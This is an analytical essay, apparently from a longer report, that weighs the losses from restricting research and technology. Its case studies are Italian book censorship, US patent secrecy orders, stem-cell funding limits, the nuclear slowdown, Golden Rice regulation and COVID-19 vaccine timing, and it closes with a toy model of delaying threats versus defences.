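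To estimate what would have happened without censorship, they built a model in which every author has two possible books, one of a kind the Church permits and one of a kind it forbids. A printer publishes whichever is worth more, given its quality and what buyers will pay. The next generation of authors reads the available books, keeps the best idea of each kind and tries to improve on it. If R is the number of forbidden books for each permitted one, and censors remove a fraction β of the forbidden books, the model's equations reduce to

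R in the next generation = (1 − β) × R²

The ratio appears squared because an advantage counts twice. If printers publish 1.1 forbidden books for each permitted one, forbidden books are 1.1 times as attractive, and the next generation also reads 1.1 times as many of them, so without censorship the ratio rises to 1.21.

Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that censors removed 18% of forbidden books. At that rate, the forbidden share of all books grows only if it starts above 55%, compared with 50% without censorship. The share in 1470–1539 was about 52%, so even fairly mild censorship could turn growth into decline. The table applies the equation with a starting share of 51.5%, which reproduces their results for the final period.

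| Period | Forbidden share without censorship | Forbidden share with 18% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 52% | 52% |
| 1540–1609 | 53% | 48% |
| 1610–1679 | 56% | 41% |
| 1680–1749 | 62% | 29% |

Without censorship, average output per scholar would have been an estimated 43% higher in 1680–1749, up from 8.5% in 1540–1609 and 22% in 1610–1679. About half of the loss in the final period came from scholars moving to permitted subjects, where the work was of lower quality, and the rest came from later scholars being unable to read censored books.

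The 43% applies to the logarithm of publications, so the difference in actual publications is much larger. Applying it to the Italian data raises a typical scholar's total from about 30 publications to about 130, compared with 106 in Great Britain. These totals count every later edition of a book, so they reflect lasting fame as well as output.

The comparison is with a simulated Italy without censorship. As a check, Blasutto and de la Croix ran the model for Great Britain without censorship, and the results were fairly close to the British data. This is a weak test, since it covers one country and they chose the starting level to fit that country. Italy also became poorer in this period, but they estimate that the fall in income did only about a quarter as much damage as censorship. In other versions of the model, the effect of censorship ranges from 27% to 59%.

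The model also assumes that censors chose among forbidden books at random. If they mostly pursued famous authors, the average forbidden book was less outstanding than the censored ones, and the loss was smaller than the model estimates. Blasutto and de la Croix do not estimate how much censorship reduced Italian incomes.

### Secrecy orders on American patents

In July 1940, Congress authorised the US Patent Office to order that an invention be kept secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. The inventor received no patent while the order lasted and had no right of appeal. Disclosing the invention could lead to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications, and many concerned radar, codes or synthetic rubber. In November 1945, it lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

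Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared companies that had many of their wartime patent applications ordered secret with companies that had few. After adjusting for pre-war patenting, a company with half of its applications in a field under secrecy orders was about 14 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950 than one with almost none. The gap was still about 12 points in 1956–1960. Among companies with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the gap was 34 points in the first period and 20 points in the second. Companies with government research contracts showed no clear effect, perhaps because they still had a customer for their work.

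The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new terms from chemical patents. Terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were about as common as other new terms.

Gross measured the effect on later inventions by using the fact that most secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from mid-1945 stayed secret for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, and counted how often later patents cited them. Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. The difference came mainly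 from inventions made three or four years later and then faded. Long secrecy therefore seems to have prevented one generation of follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the original ideas.

The orders seem to have kept technology out of public view. Gross took words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, such as "radar" and "penicillin", and tracked their use in other patents and millions of scanned books, where it did not jump until 1945. However, the military had its own secrecy rules, which could explain part of the delay, and published words cannot show what foreign spies learned.

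Patent records also cannot show whether companies invented less or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they did less research, because small companies reacted most, even though large companies are usually better at protecting inventions without patents. The total effect on American invention is unknown. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, but they might have grown faster without the orders.

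### Limits on funding for stem-cell research

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them promising for medicine. Extracting them from a human embryo destroys it, which many people consider wrong. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

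In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern counted the papers that cited 16 important early papers in the field, separating American from foreign research. For comparison, they did the same for RNA interference, a way to switch off genes, also discovered in 1998. It was equally fashionable, but the new rule did not affect it.

They concluded that American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level after the policy change. The shortfall was 59% in 2002–2003 and 29% in 2004–2007, and by 2007 they could no longer detect a gap. After 2003, output recovered almost completely at the 25 leading American universities but only partly at other institutions. Among the leading universities, Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell below the expected level only in 2001.

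The expected level is uncertain because the Clinton administration had planned to fund this research but had not yet awarded any grants. Bush's policy therefore allowed less funding than scientists had hoped for, but more than they had received. The study also relies on citations to early papers, so it could miss research that took an entirely new direction.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers up to 2010 and found no significant effect on total American output. The two studies can be reconciled, because a severe slump in the early years would barely change the total. Of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells that the second study counted, only 42 appeared in the first five years after the discovery.

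Vakili and colleagues also compared countries by how strict their own rules were. The table gives each group's share of the world's papers.

| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

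Restrictive countries, such as Germany and Italy, often banned some research on human embryonic stem cells, and their share of papers in this field was less than half their share in the other two fields. Israel and Singapore, which had permissive rules, each produced 4% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but only 1% of those on other stem cells. Scientists and officials in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. Countries with strict laws may also have had fewer scientists who wanted to do this work, so the laws probably explain only part of the difference.

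In the United States, stem cell research became concentrated in states that paid for it. States provided $250 million in 2007, and California alone came to produce 30% of American publications in the field. But the recovery began in 2004, before most of the state money arrived, so private donors and foreign partners probably mattered more at first.

### Displacement, recovery and deterrence

In response to these restrictions, Italian scholars changed subject, American companies moved to other technologies, and much stem-cell research moved to other institutions and countries. The world loses little when research moves to an equally good laboratory, but in the Italian model the change of subject did as much damage as the loss of the banned books.

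Recovery also depended on what alternatives researchers had. Stem-cell research caught up while the federal limit was still in force, so its recovery shows how well scientists avoided the rule but is weak evidence of how quickly a field revives after a ban ends. The secrecy orders are better evidence of that. Follow-on inventions returned to normal within several years of the orders ending, but some companies were still avoiding the affected fields 15 years later. They may have lost specialised staff and equipment, or feared new orders because Congress made the secrecy system permanent in 1951. Davidson's estimate that the harm from a pause fades over time assumes that research soon returns to its old scale, which did not happen at these companies.

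All three restrictions also deterred work beyond what they directly blocked. Censors removed only 18% of forbidden books, but in the model censorship cut the share of forbidden work by more than half. A secrecy order covered a single invention and left the company free to do more research in the same field. American scientists could use federal money for approved cell lines and private money for any others, but had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories. A university that could not afford a second laboratory had a reason to avoid the unapproved lines.

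Uncertainty seems to have deterred researchers even before the stem-cell rule existed. American output was already 51% below the expected level in 2001, although Bush announced the rule only in August and papers usually take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute this early shortfall to doubts about future funding after the 2000 election. Vague or changing rules could therefore lead to a far greater loss than a clear ban on the same work.

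Two of the cases also provide evidence on whether dangerous research is unusually valuable. The censored scholars were far more prominent than their colleagues, and the secret patents received over 50% more citations than typical patents from the same field and year. In both cases, an estimate based on the average return to research would probably have understated the loss.

### From a local restriction to a global one

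Studies of local restrictions usually compare the restricted place with somewhere else. This can make research that has only moved look like a large loss, and it can miss a worldwide loss completely. Suppose that, without restrictions, American scientists would have published 100 papers in a field and foreign scientists another 100, and that a restriction removes 40% of the papers wherever it applies.

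| Restriction | American papers | Foreign papers | American shortfall compared with foreign output | Loss to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States only, and foreigners do all the missing work | 60 | 140 | 57% | 0% |
| United States only, and foreigners do none of it | 60 | 100 | 40% | 20% |
| Everywhere | 60 | 60 | 0% | 40% |

The measured shortfall is largest when the world loses nothing and falls to zero when the global loss is greatest. The shares of world papers that Vakili and colleagues report have a similar limitation, because they always add up to 100% and so show where research happened but not how much the world lost. Comparing worldwide output in the restricted field with that in an unrestricted field could reveal a global loss, as long as researchers had not moved between the two.

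The 59% shortfall of 2002–2003 is therefore hard to apply to a global rule. American and foreign output had been about equal before the policy, so if foreign laboratories did all the work that Americans gave up, American output fell by only 42%. If they did none of that work, American output fell by the full 59%. A similar limit on public funding in every country might at first cut output by between 42% and 59%. An outright ban could cut it further, because it would also stop privately funded research.

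A global restriction would in several ways do more harm than the local cases suggest. Patients in a country that bans a line of research can still benefit from treatments developed abroad, and its scientists can read foreign papers or join foreign teams. Voters can also see what they are missing when other countries make progress, which can help end a ban. The Church struggled to enforce the Index outside Italy, so British and Dutch scholars could pursue ideas it had condemned. The historian Amir Alexander argues that calculus would not exist if the Jesuits had succeeded in suppressing the idea of infinitely small quantities. Blasutto and de la Croix consider this exaggerated, and cite a reviewer who thought mathematics had too much momentum to stop. But much of that momentum came from countries the Church could not control.

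In other ways the local cases could overstate the loss from a global rule. An American company under a secrecy order risked losing foreign markets to rivals that faced no such order, which gave it an extra reason to leave the field. A global rule would apply to its rivals too. If nobody could use embryonic cells, more scientists would work on substitutes, such as adult stem cells, and might make them more useful. And if reliable enforcement made it clear what was allowed, researchers would have less reason to avoid permitted work.

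Leaks reduce the benefits of a restriction as well as the losses from it. If a dangerous experiment moves to another country, the world keeps the knowledge and most of the danger. A global ban that nobody could evade would prevent more harm but also lose more knowledge, so the small loss from a leaky ban is no evidence that a global one would be worth the knowledge lost.

A global regime might also be harder to recover from. In the Italian model, forbidden work had fallen to 29% of books by 1680–1749. If censorship had ended then, the share would still have dropped to about 14% over the next seventy years, because authors would have had fewer good forbidden books to build on. The model exaggerates this effect, since in it one kind of book almost always displaces the other eventually. It also leaves out books from abroad, which could have revived the forbidden subjects in Italy once censorship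 ended. After a global ban, researchers would have only old publications and what their teachers remembered.

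## Two technologies held back: nuclear power and Golden Rice

Nuclear power and Golden Rice, a genetically modified rice meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency, both existed before fear of harm slowed their spread. This makes the losses easier to estimate than those from restrictions on research, where nobody knows what scientists would have found. In both cases people probably missed benefits worth more than the harm that caution avoided, but the best-known estimates look too high. The estimate that the nuclear slowdown cost 318 million years of life may be more than ten times too high. The estimate that India lost 1.4 million years of life without Golden Rice assumes that farmers could have planted it in 2002.

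### From Chernobyl to air pollution

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, melted down and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares the growth in operating reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After 1986, growth was lower by an average of 0.301 reactors per country per year, and almost all of the slowdown was in democracies. Over 38 years that comes to 0.301 × 34 × 38, or 389 missing reactors, compared with the 441 the world has now.

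*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported that nuclear capacity reduces the number of coal-fired plants. Makarin and colleagues used satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to measure particles in the air over the city nearest each new nuclear plant. Excluding China, the particle measure fell by almost 20% once a plant began operating. They used a University of Chicago index to convert this fall into a gain in life expectancy, then multiplied the gain by the local population. This gave about 816,000 years of life saved per plant, or about 318 million years lost for the 389 missing plants, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

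Makarin and colleagues call the calculation preliminary and warn against taking it literally. Its clearest fault is that it multiplies the number of missing reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, and a plant often has several reactors. The United States has 93 reactors at 54 plants. At that ratio, the worldwide loss falls from 318 million years of life to about 185 million. A gain in life expectancy also builds up over a lifetime of breathing cleaner air, so people would not yet have lost many of these years.

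The estimate of 389 missing reactors is also uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about 70 to 710, and two other versions of the statistical model give roughly 790 and 880. In Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), an economist thinks the life-expectancy index is somewhat high but accepts that Chernobyl killed far more people by keeping coal plants open than by radiation.

### Three Mile Island and the missing innovation

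*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) estimates how American nuclear power would have developed without an earlier accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The meltdown released little radiation and injured nobody. Poberejsky and Gex combined other countries' reactor fleets into an artificial United States, weighted to resemble the real one before 1979. By 2020 the artificial United States had 284 reactors, compared with 96 in the real one.

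Poberejsky and Gex also argue that the accident stopped reactors from becoming more powerful. Patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year to about 30 in 1980. Companies had begun building larger reactors in years with more of these patents, by about 7 megawatts for each additional patent. Poberejsky and Gex estimated how many patents were missing and concluded that a new reactor could by now produce 4,000 megawatts instead of 1,250.

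In this scenario, nuclear power replaces oil first, then coal, then gas, and American power stations emit about 55 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide between 1979 and 2020. At 40 deaths from air pollution per million tonnes, that prevents 2.26 million premature deaths.

The argument about innovation is weak. Reactor size was clearly linked to patents for radiation protection but not to patents for nuclear reactors. The patent category with the strongest link, obtaining energy, also covers uses of radiation unrelated to power stations. Without larger reactors, the estimate falls to 1.23 million deaths.

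The death rate is also uncertain. Poberejsky and Gex cite European research that implies about 24.5 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide from coal. For Japan's reactor shutdowns after 2011, they cite 23,000 deaths from 2.2 billion tonnes, or about 10 per million tonnes. Modern Japanese power stations were probably cleaner than American ones in the 1980s, so the European rate seems a better guide. The table uses the European rate, then halves the number of extra reactors as an illustration.

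| Assumptions | US deaths avoided, 1979–2020 |
|---|---|
| About 190 more reactors, and much larger ones | 2.26 million |
| More reactors of ordinary size | 1.23 million |
| Also 24.5 deaths per million tonnes instead of 40 | 750,000 |
| Also half as many extra reactors | 380,000 |

If each death means ten lost years of life, the last three rows come to between 4 million and 12 million years. Makarin and colleagues attribute 141 million lost years to a similar number of missing American reactors. Their figure is very hard to believe, because spread over 38 years it would mean about 370,000 deaths a year, more than a tenth of all deaths in the United States. Scaling the lower range up to the world in the same proportion gives roughly 9 million to 28 million lost years, which is still an enormous loss.

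### Would construction have continued?

The two studies largely count the same missing American reactors, 173 in one and 188 in the other, so adding their results together would count most of the loss twice. They also disagree about the cause. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 did not immediately slow the growth in operating reactors, because a reactor takes about seven and a half years to build and the ones that opened in the early 1980s were already under construction. American regulators had issued about 11 construction permits a year since the mid-1960s. After 1979 they issued none until 2012, so American construction would have stopped in the 1990s even without Chernobyl.

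The nuclear industry was in trouble before either accident. About 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) found that in seven countries that built 58% of the world's power reactors, costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. The artificial United States is also a generous comparison, because Poberejsky and Gex consider countries that cut back their own programmes, such as Sweden and Spain, unsuitable for it. In 1970 the artificial United States had only 49 reactors, while the real one had 78.

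However, opposition may itself have raised costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. Regulators often changed their requirements during construction. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion while they were being built, and the final cost was higher. Recent Chinese reactors cost about $2 billion each. If opposition caused part of that difference, an analyst who treats high costs as an independent reason for the slowdown will understate the effect of the restrictions.

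Fear of nuclear power also helped its competitors. Makarin and colleagues found that in the election cycle after Chernobyl, fossil fuel companies' political donations rose by about 40% relative to other companies' donations. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving more speeches against it.

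If the lives saved are given a dollar value, that value has to be compared with the cost of the reactors. Even at the $23 billion estimate for the Georgia pair, 190 reactors would cost about $2.2 trillion. Saving 750,000 lives is worth $10.7 trillion at the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, but only $750 billion if each death prevented saves ten years of life and each year is worth $100,000. On the second valuation, the reactors would be worth their cost only if savings on the fuel and power stations they replaced, or the benefits of less climate change, made up the difference.

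### What the plants would have replaced

The health benefit of a reactor depends mostly on whether it replaces coal. American utilities greatly expanded coal power while they were cancelling reactors, so many of the reactors that were never built would have replaced coal at first. Later ones would increasingly have replaced gas, which causes much less air pollution. When a large American nuclear plant closed in 2012, gas-fired plants in the same state replaced most of its output. Poberejsky and Gex assume the same number of deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide for every fuel, which overstates the benefit of replacing gas.

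Studying closures avoids some of this guesswork, because researchers can observe which power stations run more afterwards. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) studied Germany, which closed half of its nuclear plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. According to Makarin and colleagues, the study found that Germany burned more fossil fuel, local air pollution rose, and the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. This is better evidence than the worldwide estimates, but it concerns plants that were already built, so it cannot show whether new ones would have been worth their construction cost.

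### Accidents and weapons

The worldwide and American totals don't subtract the harm from accidents that the extra reactors might have caused, but a rough calculation suggests that this harm would have been much smaller than the benefit. If the 389 missing reactors had opened at a steady rate over 38 years, they would have operated for about 7,400 reactor-years. The world has had two very severe accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, about 0.7 more would be expected from the extra reactors. Even if each accident killed 50,000 people and shortened each victim's life by 20 years, the expected loss would be about 740,000 years of life, compared with a benefit of at least 9 million years.

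That death toll is a deliberately high estimate. After Fukushima, the Japanese government counted 2,313 deaths among evacuees from causes other than radiation, and a United Nations committee expected no discernible increase in radiation-related disease among the public. The financial damage is more certain. Japan put the cost of dealing with the accident at 21.5 trillion yen (about $166 billion), and The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown, Why Is the Ukrainian Government Pushing* puts Chernobyl's economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

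For Germany, avoiding an accident as costly as Fukushima would justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year only if the closed plants had a 2% to 5% chance of one each year. At the historical rate, ten reactors have about a 0.1% chance per year. An accident in a densely populated part of Germany could cost several times as much as Fukushima, but avoiding it would still not justify the annual cost.

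Slowing construction also did less for safety than one might expect from the number of reactors never built, because utilities kept older reactors running. Makarin and colleagues estimate that after Chernobyl the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere, and that older designs have more accidents.

Nuclear weapons could change the result more than accidents could. Civilian programmes can give a country materials and expertise that help it build a bomb. If a nuclear war killed 100 million people who would each have lived another 40 years, 4 billion years of life would be lost. Raising the total probability of such a war by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points would then cancel the extra reactors' benefit of 9 million to 28 million years. Nobody has a good estimate of how much the reactors would raise it. The effect was probably small in the United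 States and Britain, which already had nuclear weapons and account for more than half of the missing reactors. A programme that spread reactors to many new countries would be harder to defend on these numbers.

### Golden Rice and the value of waiting

Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections such as measles. The body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which ordinary rice grains don't contain. In 1999 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer developed a prototype of Golden Rice, which does contain it. Environmental groups, including Greenpeace, opposed the rice because it is genetically modified, and by the early 2010s no country had approved it for farming.

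Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, asked how large the feared harm must have seemed for India's delay to make sense. A government unsure about a permanent harm may reasonably wait for more information, even if the expected benefits of acting now exceed the costs. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

In their model, N is the value of Golden Rice after ordinary costs such as breeding and publicity, and G is the feared cost. Introducing the rice now is worth N − G. If the government waits, there is a probability q that the fears will prove unfounded, and it then introduces the rice. If they prove justified, it never does. The information arrives at a rate h, so the expected wait is 1/h years. With a discount rate of r, waiting is worth q × N × h / (r + h). Introducing the rice now is better if

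G < N × [r + (1 − q)h] / (r + h)

Wesseler and Zilberman put N at $2.76 billion for India, using a cautious estimate of the health benefits and valuing a year of healthy life at only $500. They set q at 50%, the expected wait at ten years and the discount rate at about 3%. Waiting is then worth $1.07 billion, so it is better than introducing the rice immediately only if the feared cost exceeds $1.70 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $199 million a year. It is about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice.

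The model subtracts all of G from the value of immediate introduction, even though the fears may be unfounded, so G makes most sense as an expected cost. If the fears were justified, the actual harm would have to be larger than G, as the table shows for a ten-year wait.

| Chance that the fears are unfounded | Expected cost that justifies waiting | Harm if the fears are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
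| 50% | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 90% | $0.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

Wesseler and Zilberman infer the $199 million threshold from the delay itself, assuming the government was weighing costs and benefits. Nobody has measured harm of that size. They count political costs, such as lost votes, among those an official may perceive. Officials may also simply have avoided a controversial decision. The model does explain why opponents gain by raising new doubts shortly before a decision. If an answer seems only a year away, waiting costs little, and the threshold falls from $1.7 billion to $1.4 billion.

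The health loss is simpler to calculate. Golden Rice would save about 204,000 years of healthy life in India each year, so a ten-year delay loses 2.04 million, or 1.42 million after discounting. The annual saving is less than a tenth of the harm that vitamin A deficiency was thought to cause in India each year, so the estimate doesn't depend on the rice solving the whole problem.

### Was the crop ready, and would people have eaten it?

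Critics replied that Golden Rice was not ready in 2002 and that other remedies for vitamin A deficiency already existed. The first objection is serious because versions of the rice contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and breeders developed the richer ones after the 1999 prototype. Early versions may also have yielded less than ordinary rice. If a useful variety could have reached farmers only in 2007, the undiscounted loss by 2012 halves to about 1 million years. If it could not have reached them before 2012, the rules caused no loss in that decade.

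In their reply, *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) said that they took the 2002 date from experienced breeders, and that regulation was one reason the crop was late. Regulators approve each insertion of new genes separately, so breeders chose a single insertion and crossed it into local varieties one at a time, when they could have worked on many in parallel. This shows that regulation caused part of the technical delay, but not how much.

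On the second objection, they answered that vitamin A deficiency remained common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite other programmes, and that the alternatives were likely to be expensive. But deficiency has become much less deadly. Their paper uses a figure of 71,600 child deaths a year for India alone, while one estimate for 2021 puts deaths from deficiency worldwide at about 17,000. The $1.7 billion threshold depends on the average yearly benefit continuing forever, so it is probably too high even if the estimated loss in the first decade is about right.

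A newer and very rough calculation for the whole world over two decades gives about 106,000 child deaths and 7 million to 12 million lost years of healthy life. Critics say it relies on death rates from the 1990s and could be several times too high.

All these estimates also depend on farmers growing the rice and families eating it. *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), published by ISAAA, which promotes agricultural biotechnology, describes a Philippine study in which acceptance was associated with communication about the rice and with how easily people thought they could buy it. The study suggests that approval alone would not have delivered the full benefit.

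### The ruling in the Philippines

In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow Golden Rice, beginning in 17 pilot areas. ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* reports that food regulators in the United States, Canada, and Australia and New Zealand had also approved it. But in April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the growing permit after a petition by Greenpeace and a farmers' group. Bautista reports in *CA stops GMO production* that the court found no consensus on safety and placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to change the status quo. The court also criticised the government for waiting for reports of problems instead of monitoring the crops itself.

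The country's national science academy objected to the delay, and the government's rice institute appealed. In December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The ruling has not stopped all modified crops. Philippine farmers grow genetically modified corn on 741,000 hectares. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, won approval for commercial growing in April 2026.

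The court asked whether serious and irreversible harm was possible. The option-value model also counts what people lose while they wait, including children's deaths and blindness, which are just as irreversible. In the model, waiting has option value only if the government learns something in the meantime. If h is zero, the threshold rises to the whole $2.76 billion, and a ban makes sense only if the expected harm exceeds all the benefits.

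The Court of Appeals ordered officials to submit better plans for risk assessment and monitoring, which could produce useful information. But it also stopped commercial growing, the most direct way to find out how the rice affects the environment and people's health at scale. A ban combined with continued field trials would be much easier to justify as a way of gathering information.

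## When restrictions also slow protective technology

A restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe can also delay the tools that would limit one. By the available estimates, each month of delay to COVID-19 vaccines would have caused between about 90,000 and 1.6 million more deaths. A restriction shortens the dangerous period between the arrival of a threat and the arrival of a defence only if it delays the threat by more than it delays the defence. It cannot delay natural threats, such as new strains of flu.

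### The research behind the vaccines

Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and vaccination outside clinical trials began on 8 December. A new vaccine usually takes a decade or more (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026, *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*). COVID-19 vaccines came faster partly because governments spent heavily, and partly because scientists had already solved several of the hardest problems while working on other diseases.

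The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In 1990 researchers showed that mouse muscle produces a foreign protein after an injection of mRNA. Synthetic mRNA also caused inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that a small chemical change largely prevented it. The fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells came from work on other genetic medicines. Scientists studying RSV, a common respiratory virus, had learned to hold a viral protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. By 2017 some of them had helped do the same for the coronavirus that causes MERS.

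Most of the expected loss from a ban on coronavirus research in 2015 would have come from the small chance of a much worse coronavirus. An analyst who left out that chance would have found almost no loss, because SARS had disappeared and MERS had killed fewer than 1,000 people.

### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, simulated the pandemic with and without vaccines in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the year from 8 December 2020, or 63% of those that would otherwise have occurred, when they fitted the model to excess deaths (deaths above the normal number). The estimate was 14.4 million when they fitted it to officially reported COVID-19 deaths.

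*Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that vaccination averted only 2.5 million deaths by October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. A medical journal published the study in July 2025, according to HealthDay's *Study estimates COVID-19 vaccinations prevented more than 2.5 million deaths* (2025). About 1.1 million of those averted deaths were in the period before the Omicron variant, roughly the year that Watson and colleagues studied, so the two estimates for that year differ by a factor of 13 to 18.

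Ioannidis and colleagues used simple multiplication instead of simulating how the virus spreads:

lives saved = N × P × F × E

The number of lives a vaccine saves in an age group is the number of people vaccinated, times the share who would otherwise have caught the virus, times the share of infections that kill, times the vaccine's effectiveness against death. About 275 million people aged 60 to 69 received a vaccine before Omicron and before they had ever been infected. If 20% of them would otherwise have caught the virus, 0.5% of infections kill, and the vaccine was 75% effective against death, it saved about 200,000 of them.

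This method doesn't count people whom vaccines protected indirectly by slowing the spread of the virus. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* shows that a count of direct benefits is a lower bound as long as vaccination does not increase other people's risk. But indirect protection explains little of the gap, since it accounts for only 21% of the 19.8 million. Most of the disagreement is over how many people would have caught the virus in 2021 and what share of them would have died. Even if P is 40% instead of 20%, the direct estimate for the period before Omicron rises only to 2.2 million.

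Both estimates have weaknesses. Watson and colleagues assume that people would have mixed just as much without vaccines, but many governments lifted restrictions because people had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, those governments would have kept restrictions for longer, which would have prevented some of the 19.8 million deaths but made people endure longer lockdowns.

The lower estimate is hard to reconcile with other studies. Ioannidis and colleagues cite one that found 1.6 million lives saved by March 2023 in 34 European countries and territories. These have less than a tenth of the world's population, but would account for almost two thirds of the lower estimate's worldwide total. Another study, described by USC Schaeffer, found about 2.4 million deaths averted in 141 countries between January and August 2021 alone. The true figure for the first year is probably several million.

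The years of life saved are fewer than one might expect from either death toll. About 90% of the people saved in the lower estimate were 60 or older, and Ioannidis and colleagues assume that they had only half the remaining life expectancy of others their age. Under that assumption, each life saved adds about six years on average.

### What a few months' delay would have cost

*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) uses an extended version of Watson and colleagues' model to estimate that starting vaccination 232 days earlier, 100 days after the virus's genome was published, would have prevented 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021. The table divides each study's total evenly over the months it covers.

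| Basis of the estimate | Deaths from one month of delay | Deaths from three months of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, fitted to excess deaths | 1.65 million | 5.0 million |
| Barnsley and colleagues | 1.1 million | 3.3 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, before Omicron | 90,000 | 270,000 |

The actual loss would have depended on timing. A delay just before a large wave, such as the Delta wave in India in spring 2021, would have done far more harm than one during a quiet period. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* estimates that vaccines saved about 58,000 people over 60 in Brazil in the first seven months, and that an earlier start could have saved another 47,000.

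People would also have changed their behaviour. Barnsley and colleagues estimate that if governments had lifted restrictions sooner in response to earlier vaccines, the result would have been 5.76 million lives saved and an average of 70 fewer days of restrictions per country. A delay would likewise have led to some mix of more deaths and longer restrictions.

Barnsley and colleagues value the life-years in their main estimate at $14.35 trillion, or about $62 billion for each of the 232 days. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that developing and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion. At that daily value, getting vaccines a day and a half earlier would have been worth as much as they cost. Using the lowest death toll in the table and the same value per death, vaccines would have had to arrive about two weeks earlier to be worth that much.

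### Delaying the threat and the defence

Engineered threats differ from natural ones because a restriction can delay them too. Suppose that a threat becomes possible in year A and a good defence arrives later, in year D. If a restriction delays the threat by a years and the defence by d years, the dangerous period lasts

(D − A) + (d − a) years

The period becomes shorter only if a is greater than d.

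All the numbers in the following example are invented. Without any restriction, terrorists could make a catastrophic pathogen from 2030, and a defence that works against most pathogens arrives in 2035. The risk of catastrophe is 1% a year before the defence exists and 0.1% a year afterwards. The last column gives the total risk from 2030 to 2060.

| Policy | Threat begins | Defence arrives | Years without a defence | Total risk by 2060 |
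|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2030 | 2035 | 5 | 7.3% |
| Everything arrives five years later | 2035 | 2040 | 5 | 6.8% |
| Broad ban that leaks | 2032 | 2043 | 11 | 12.0% |
| Broad ban with strict enforcement | 2040 | 2043 | 3 | 4.6% |
| Narrow rule | 2034 | 2036 | 2 | 4.3% |

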